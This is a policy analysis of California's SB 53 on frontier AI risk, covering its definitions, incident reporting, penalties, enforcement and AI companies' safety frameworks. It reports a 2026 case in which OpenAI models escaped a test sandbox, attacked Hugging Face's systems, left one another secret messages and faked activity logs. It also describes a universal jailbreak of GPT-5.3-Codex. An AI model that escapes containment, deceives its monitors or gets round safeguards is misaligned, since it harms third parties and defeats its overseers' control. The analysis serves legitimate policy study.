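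One reason is that developers test what a model can do, and a model that can break into a network by itself can usually help a person do so. Tests for autonomous attacks therefore also reveal much of the danger from assisted ones. They may miss a model that is too unreliable to complete an attack alone but can save a skilled attacker weeks of work. Companies that test for this kind of help go beyond the definition, and could revise their frameworks to stop doing so.

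### Accidents, other crimes and authorised tests

The definition also omits many accidents. If a model running a water-treatment plant added the wrong dose of a chemical and poisoned 200 people, it would not have helped make a weapon, carried out an attack, committed a listed crime or evaded anyone's control. In its findings, the legislature mentions "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, but an ordinary malfunction fits none of the three items, regardless of how many people it kills.

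The list of crimes is also short. The July version included any "serious or violent felony", which in California covers arson and kidnapping. Under the final text, an unsupervised model that burned down $2 billion of empty buildings might fall outside the definition, unless it did so through a cyberattack or had evaded someone's control. Goodwin (2025) adds that the law does not address more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

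SB 53's wording may be too broad in one respect, because it doesn't define "cyberattack". Companies often hire specialists to attack their systems to find weaknesses, and disclose.io points out that an automated tool may run such a test without supervision. Connecticut deals with this by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised. In California, a test that the owner has agreed to falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk mainly because it is so unlikely to cause harm on the required scale.

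### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public, lawful activity of the federal government, and a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. The exclusion for federal activity would cover a lawful American military cyber operation, but not one by a foreign government or a U.S. state.

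The most important exclusion covers information that the public can already get, in the same or "substantially similar" form, without using a foundation model. If a model repeats a published description of a pathogen, the risk from that description does not count as catastrophic risk.

The scope of the definition depends heavily on what "substantially similar" means. A model might draw on twelve papers to write one procedure, adapt it to the user's equipment and explain why the first attempt failed. The facts may all have been public, but not in that form. The committee's concern with marginal risk supports treating this case as covered by the definition.

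SB 53's exclusion for public information is wider than SB 1047's in one way. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, whereas SB 53 requires only that the information be publicly accessible. If the whole procedure for making a dangerous virus appears in one obscure paper that only a virologist would know to look for, a developer could argue that the exclusion applies, even though its model gave the procedure to people who would not otherwise have found it.

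In another way the exclusion is strict. A developer can't defend its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer, because a foundation model doesn't count as a public source. Without this rule, the first dangerous model on the market could excuse all the later ones. (It is less clear what happens if someone posts a model's answer on an ordinary website.)

The committee lists the exclusions for public information, share values and federal activity among the changes that lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns.

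### A wider definition for whistleblowers

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers, which protects certain employees who report serious dangers, contains a second definition of catastrophic risk. It has the same thresholds and three items, but it applies to any foundation model from a frontier developer, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The difference could matter a great deal because a dangerous model can fall below the threshold, as Anthropic's Mythos may have done. If a company has trained one model above the threshold and a more dangerous one below it, the main definition covers only the first. The law would still protect an employee responsible for assessing serious risks who reported a danger from the second.

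The wider definition does not close the gap for cyberattacks, since it repeats the condition about human oversight.

### Too narrow or too speculative?

The case that the definition is too narrow is strongest for cyberattacks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that several companies have found people using their models for offensive cyberattacks. It seems strange for a law on catastrophic risk to leave out a form of misuse with some of the best evidence behind it. A Michigan bill, by contrast, covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a foundation model.

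Broadening the definition of catastrophic risk to cover more risks would burden developers less under SB 53 than under a law like SB 1047, because SB 53 does not ban the release of models.

But broader wording could also hinder legitimate security testing, because developers often can't tell whether a request comes from a criminal or from someone paid to test a network. disclose.io worries that a legal duty to manage the risk of assisted attacks would give companies another reason to refuse both. It acknowledges that this is an inference, since none of the bills requires companies to refuse such requests and many already did so before the bills existed. Lawmakers could avoid most of the problem by covering expert-level assistance with a cyberattack, as they already do for weapons, and by adopting Connecticut's rule that an attack must be unauthorised.

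Industry groups made the opposite complaint. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told the committee in July 2025 that the definition was vague and captured "a wide array of hypothetical scenarios". It objected particularly to the idea of a model evading human control, and feared that companies would be investigated for what a model might enable rather than what it had done. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the subjective terms in the whistleblower rule, which depends partly on the same definition.

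The complaint about vagueness is fair. The legislature partly addressed it by removing some of the broadest wording, but "material" has no numerical threshold, and two careful companies could apply it differently. The complaint that the scenarios are hypothetical has become much weaker. In the Hugging Face case, models escaped from a test and attacked another company's systems without anyone telling them to, which fits the items on both autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. The case does not show that such conduct will kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, but a law meant to prevent disasters has to cover some that haven't happened yet.

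SB 53's exact thresholds are hard to defend on principle. A New Jersey bill sets its threshold at 25 deaths, and Michigan's requires more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The choice of casualty threshold probably makes little difference for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone infect 25 people could usually help them infect 60. The $1 billion threshold matters more, since cyberattacks and frauds vary widely in size and many serious ones cost less. Lowering that figure, or counting linked attacks together, would probably cover more risks than any change to the casualty threshold.

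SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who is regulated. The department has no corresponding duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, and only the legislature can change the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this manageable in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but warns that Congress could take years to correct the same text in a federal law.

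## What SB 53 requires developers to do about catastrophic risk

SB 53 lets a large frontier developer decide most of what goes into its framework, and it sets no level that catastrophic risk must be below before a model goes on sale.

Most of the duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. This table places them on the ladder of duties described earlier.

| Duty | Who has it | Place on the ladder |
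|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a frontier AI framework | Large developers | Assess and disclose |
| Implement the framework and comply with it | Large developers | Follow one's own plan |
| Review the framework yearly, and publish material changes with a justification | Large developers | Assess and disclose |
| Publish basic facts about a new model by the time of its release | All frontier developers | Assess and disclose |
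| Publish summaries of risk assessments by the time of release | Large developers | Assess and disclose |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | Large developers | Assess and disclose |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Assess and disclose |
| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large developers | Assess and disclose |
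| Keep risk below "unreasonable" | Nobody | No such duty |
| Keep risk below a stated level | Nobody | No such duty |

### What the framework must contain

The California Legislature listed ten topics for the framework, and the developer must describe how it "approaches" each of them. Three of the topics bear directly on how much risk remains:

- defining and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
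- applying mitigations based on the results of those assessments
- reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate, as part of deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company

The other topics include outside evaluators, internal governance and the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

Because of the word "approaches", a developer can satisfy the item on mitigations by describing how it applies them, regardless of how well they work. The developer must also explain how it judges whether the mitigations are adequate, but it chooses the test. The act doesn't prohibit releasing a model whose mitigations fail that test, although the developer's own framework might.

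The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that it requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI probably overstates the point. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a company can face a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant" document. The Attorney General could argue that such a statement contains no protocols and so is not compliant.

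A weak plan would be much harder to challenge, because the act gives courts no standard for deciding that a plan is too weak. For example, a company could promise to ask each model 50 questions about pathogens and to add a filter if the model answers more than 40 correctly. That is a protocol for assessing and mitigating a risk.

### "Due care" in the findings

The phrase "due care" appears only in the legislature's findings. The legislature says there that it intends to create more transparency, but that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

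A legislature's findings explain why it passed a law. Courts use them to interpret unclear provisions, but findings don't normally create duties, and no operative section of SB 53 requires due care. A company that carelessly releases a dangerous model therefore violates SB 53 only if it also breaks its framework, misleads people or fails to make a required disclosure. Brookings describes SB 53 as creating a "duty of care" for courts and regulators to apply, but that description fits SB 1047 better.

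SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person could still sue for negligence. The framework might help the plaintiff by showing which dangers the company had recognised and which precautions it had thought worth taking.

### Following the framework, and changing it

The act's most demanding duty is to comply with the framework, and the first public dispute about it came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant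 to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability in tests, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

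Before SB 53, breaking its framework would mainly have embarrassed OpenAI. Now it could lead to a penalty, and outsiders could accuse the company of a violation by comparing the published framework with its published account of the release. But whether OpenAI had broken the framework would depend on what it meant by its own wording, so companies have a reason to write loose conditions.

A developer can also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change doesn't need state approval, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

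The 30 days seem to run from the change itself, so a company might drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model without it on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that the company must comply with the framework that is public on the day of release, since the same section requires it to publish the framework it follows. The text doesn't settle this. Either way, the company must eventually explain the change publicly and may not give a misleading account of how it manages catastrophic risk.

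### Risk assessments and false statements

A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and describe its other steps under the framework. It may publish all this when it releases the model, so people outside the company may have no chance to object beforehand. It may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally describe and justify any redactions, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

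A developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. A company that hasn't assessed its internal use therefore has nothing to send, though it would be violating its framework if it had promised an assessment there. The committee's analysis shows that lawmakers took internal-use assessments out of the bill's public disclosure rules to address opponents' concerns.

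The ban on false statements exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exception would not cover an executive's statement that a model is harmless if the executive sincerely believed it but had ignored the company's own test results.

The exception also covers only statements. If OpenAI had honestly and reasonably misread its framework in February, the exception might have excused its claim to have complied, but would not have excused a failure to apply the safeguards.

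### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. *Stolen or altered weights.* Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. *Catastrophe.* A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. *Loss of control.* The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
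4. *Deception.* A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to an injury, however dangerous the model was. The committee lists this requirement of actual harm among the late changes that narrowed the bill.

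A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Most companies would surely call the police if they learned that terrorists had stolen their model and were about to use it, but this rule might not require them to warn anyone, because the theft would not yet have hurt anybody.

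The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models in July 2026 showed how narrow the definition is. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The item on loss of control does not apply because nobody was physically hurt. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

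That second reason is doubtful. The exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local, citing an investigation by METR, reports that copies of the models, known as agents, left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique for getting around monitoring. It is harder to say whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", but an escape followed by an attack on another company is fairly good evidence that it did.

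Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August. In a later statement to Mission Local, Cal OES said only that the law was not meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. The item on deception also applies only to frontier models, so the state would have had to show that at least one of the models involved was trained using more than 10^26 operations.

### Penalties

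A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited statement. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million for each one. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. If keeping a promise in its framework would delay a release by three weeks and cost a company $60 million in sales, it would take 60 violations at the maximum penalty to match that cost. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a release that omits two promised safeguards might be one violation, two, or a new one each day. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may well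 deter a large company more than the penalty does.

The clause also applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish basic facts, avoid false statements and report incidents. It allows only monetary penalties. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a release, but SB 53 does not. California's general law against unlawful business practices might fill both gaps, since it lets the state seek court orders and penalties for violations of other laws.

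### Enforcement so far

No court is known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. When the Midas Project made its accusation, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme at the time, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

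Bonta responded more strongly to the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company. According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products were, and that its poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

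Misleading the public about catastrophic risk could violate SB 53, but California's older consumer-protection laws also prohibit deceptive claims, so the lawsuit may not test the act. SB 53 imposes no general duty to be careful, so the allegation about poor security would be hard to bring under it unless OpenAI had broken its framework or misdescribed its practices.

Official guidance is sparse. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that hosts the reporting portal, lists the reports developers can submit, repeats the legislature's remark about due care and links to the bill.

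California has not yet published any incident data under the act. Cal OES must produce annual reports of anonymised, combined information beginning on 1 January 2027. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies were involved.

### Disclosure first, or a safety standard?

In November 2025, ARI called SB 53 a good first step for transparency but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. Its most serious complaint is that a company could discover a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. That is correct unless the company has promised a response in its framework. ARI wants the law to require reasonable safeguards and prohibit releases that pose an unreasonable risk. It also wants government agencies to set minimum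 safety measures, outside auditors to check compliance, and federal experts to have emergency powers.

Two reports from late 2026 defend starting with disclosure. In *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Singer and colleagues argue in their Carnegie report that SB 53 will generate the evidence lawmakers need to write better rules later. They add that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", so they disagree with ARI more about timing than about what the law should eventually require.

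The Carnegie argument depends on the evidence reaching the government, and the record from 2026 is mixed. Outsiders used OpenAI's published framework and safety report to challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. But the state received no required report under SB 53 about the Hugging Face attack, the sort of event lawmakers needed to understand. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it had let in, who could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

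Lawmakers could close this gap without adopting a safety standard by requiring companies to report model escapes and stolen weights even when no one is hurt. Singer and colleagues themselves say California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The gap is therefore more an argument against SB 53's definition of an incident than against disclosure as a first step.

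SB 53 relies heavily on trust that what companies disclose is accurate. The slogan "trust but verify" comes from the working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which ARI quotes as warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". Lawmakers removed a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030, and the act doesn't provide for routine inspections. The Attorney General can investigate and issue subpoenas even without evidence of a violation, but SB 53 doesn't require the office to do so. ARI predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and the events of 2026 largely match that prediction.

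Bailey's point about the pace of change is persuasive against detailed technical rules. OpenAI's test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages, and the models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw in that service. A regulator writing an isolation rule in 2025 might well have permitted the same arrangement. ARI's proposal for minimum safety measures has this weakness, though an agency could update its rules faster than a legislature.

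The same point is much weaker against a general duty of reasonable care, which doesn't prescribe a particular precaution and so doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. Companies would be less certain about what the law required, which is a real disadvantage, but they could still publish the same frameworks and reports while the duty applied.

How long lawmakers can safely rely on disclosure depends on the type of risk. Cyber risk tends to come with warnings, because models can cause small and medium-sized incidents that lawmakers can learn from before they cause a disaster. An AI-assisted pandemic might give no such warning, and if the first clear evidence is the outbreak itself, lawmakers who wait for evidence will act too late. The argument for starting with disclosure is therefore reasonable for cyber risk, provided that companies have to report the smaller incidents, but considerably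 weaker for biological risk.

OpenAI and Governor Newsom's administration now want more than disclosure. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, said in August 2026 that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, and on 18 November his administration published its recommendations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards. Developers would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. These are recommendations, and SB 53's existing duties still apply.

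## The risk thresholds companies have set for themselves

SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer for breaking the framework the developer wrote, so any limit on catastrophic risk that the law enforces has to come from that framework. The leading companies describe dangerous capabilities in some detail but are much less definite about how much risk may remain after they add safeguards. None of the four companies discussed below has set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

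### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. The framework sorts models into tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control.

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and released a second version in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). On 28 May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California's law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

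This separation may limit what the state can enforce. If OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it can argue that it broke only a voluntary policy and still followed its legal framework. The Attorney General could reply that the Preparedness Framework meets SB 53's definition of a framework, whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

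### OpenAI's thresholds for biological and cyber harm

The Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Tier 2 and Tier 3 in the legal framework cover nearly the same capabilities but carry different consequences.

| What the model can do | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | High: secure the model, and add safeguards against misuse before release | Tier 2: "appropriate" safeguards |
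| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help | Critical: halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: "appropriate" safeguards |
| Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws | High: as for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Tier 2: "appropriate" safeguards |
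| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Critical: halt further development, on the same terms | Tier 3: "appropriate" safeguards |

The firmest commitment in the legal framework is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it takes further measures to reduce that risk. OpenAI sets this limit itself by deciding what is acceptable. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm, but gives no figure for either. The promise to halt development appears only in the older document.

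OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall well below OpenAI's threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objected that the framework was too vague about how much assurance it required to be "much of a commitment".

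OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how much the standard leaves to the company's judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards. The jailbreak worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, because it expected such jailbreaks to be hard to find and its monitoring to catch people who used them. That judgment may have been sensible, but an outsider would struggle to say what test result would have failed the standard.

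OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are fairly strict, but the permitted risk still depends partly on what other companies do. SB 53 rules out similar reasoning in its definition of catastrophic risk by not counting a rival model's answers as public information.

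### What happened at the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This tested OpenAI's promise to halt development at that threshold. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

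OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) was still on hold while smaller runs went ahead. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored.

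OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the threshold counted as crossed. The framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If the date was 7 August, the smaller training runs look like further development, although OpenAI could answer that it specified the new controls the same day. If it was 1 September, the safeguards were already in place. OpenAI decides both when a model has crossed the threshold and what the Critical standard is, so a violation would be very hard to prove.

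OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached this level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Even if the framework were legally binding, missing this expectation would be unlikely to count as a violation, because OpenAI only stated an intention.

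The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, restrict access to its most advanced cyber abilities and measure the new safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But to estimate the yearly chance of disaster from the 8.5% of requests Astra didn't refuse, OpenAI would also need to know how many capable attackers will try, how often other safeguards will stop them, and how much damage the attackers who get through will do.

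### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to defining its thresholds in terms of risk. A model reaches the first biological threshold when it helps people with low or medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber threshold applies the same test to help with high-impact attacks. Expected harm combines the probability of harm with its size, so it is the right kind of quantity to limit, but Google DeepMind doesn't state how much is too much. When a model reaches a threshold, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate. Its own governance bodies decide whether to accept the safety case before general release.

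xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 does contain numbers. One condition for releasing a model was that it answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Another was that it be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An outsider could check these figures more easily than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", but they permit a great deal. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering each version of a dangerous question, someone who tried 50 versions would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The condition limits a test score, and the danger depends on what the answers contain and who receives them.

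### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic's policy has the longest record of revisions. The company loosened the policy's central promise in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The biological threshold in that version resembled OpenAI's High level. The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, which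 Anthropic promised only to keep investigating.

Smaller changes had already loosened parts of the policy. In its running record of revisions, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of the policy in the first year, including finishing one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months because Anthropic believed that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

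Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general promise to pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a "roadmap" of safety goals for Anthropic itself, and regular reports that quantify the risk from its models. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. In April it clarified that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to, but this did not commit it to pausing.

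Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument for giving up the general promise was that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

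The competition argument has some merit, since one company's pause does little to reduce the risk from the others. But the same conditions existed in 2023, and a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company that made it. Anthropic's argument also supports a law that binds every developer, which would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone.

The procedures, by contrast, became firmer. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the most recent version found, took effect on 8 July and keeps the same structure. Outsiders can now learn more about how Anthropic judges its risks than they could in 2025, but the company now promises less about what it will do if the risks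 are too high.

SB 53 did not prevent this change, and there is little evidence that the law caused it. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and had published its separate legal framework two months earlier. The company's stated reasons for the change do not include fear of penalties.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 was based on one entry in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For a model with High cyber capability, the entry requires safeguards "against misalignment" (the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". The entry concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, although news reports treated the safeguards as a condition of public release.

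OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. It acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report. The monitoring ran separately from the model's work, so it could detect harmful actions but not prevent them. If the entry applied, OpenAI's account suggests it had not fully met the requirement.

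OpenAI argued in its defence that the cyber entry applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The framework's table includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but not in the column that lists the required safeguards. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a safeguard is meant to address the risk beside it. But a second table in the document already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model with long-range autonomy has High capability in any category. If the cyber entry also applied only to models with that autonomy, it would add very little. The critics' reading is therefore more convincing, though the wording is less clear than Calvin suggested.

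There was also a dispute about whether the model had long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had only proxy tests. Because the company was uncertain about the model's cyber capability, it assumed the model had crossed that threshold, but it did not do the same for autonomy. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. However, OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out an entire severe attack without human direction, including deceiving people where necessary, which is much more demanding than finding software flaws for tens of hours.

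OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The Attorney General's office declined to discuss any investigation, and no official finding on the accusation is known. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets companies choose and change their own plans.

If the case had gone to court, the ambiguity could have helped either side. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but they also tend to interpret penalty provisions narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53 doesn't specify how courts should interpret a framework.

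It is also unclear whether OpenAI's explanation of its wording only clarified the framework or made a material change to it. OpenAI would have had to publish and justify a material change. The company promised to make the meaning explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. The legal framework it published in May omits the disputed requirement.

### Do penalties reward vague promises?

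Suppose one company promises that outside experts will spend 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards before each release, and they spend 180. Another promises "appropriate" testing and does 20 hours. The first company has broken its framework and could face a penalty under SB 53, while the second has probably complied despite testing far less. A lawyer would therefore advise either company to make the vaguer promise.

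OpenAI's legal framework fits this prediction, since it replaces several specific requirements with "appropriate" safeguards. But companies wrote vaguely before they faced penalties. The complaint about OpenAI's level of assurance dates from 2025, and Anthropic concluded from its first year that it needed "more flexibility". Even without a law, a company has reasons to avoid specific promises, because technology changes and breaking a promise is embarrassing. SB 53 adds to those reasons, but probably only a little, since its maximum penalty is $1 million.

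The effect on candour may be greater. When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had missed a testing deadline by three days, the admission cost it little and helped others learn from the mistake. A similar admission about a legal framework today could become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies may respond by checking their compliance more carefully, which is what the law intends, or by disclosing fewer minor failures. (Anthropic nonetheless supported monetary penalties for broken commitments when Anthropic endorsed SB 53.)

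Companies also face some pressure to make firm commitments and keep them. Journalists and advocacy groups can compare companies' frameworks and criticise the weakest, and a company that sells itself as careful has a reputation to lose. Publicity is probably the strongest of these pressures, because it can hurt a company for making a vague promise as well as for breaking one. But it didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause.

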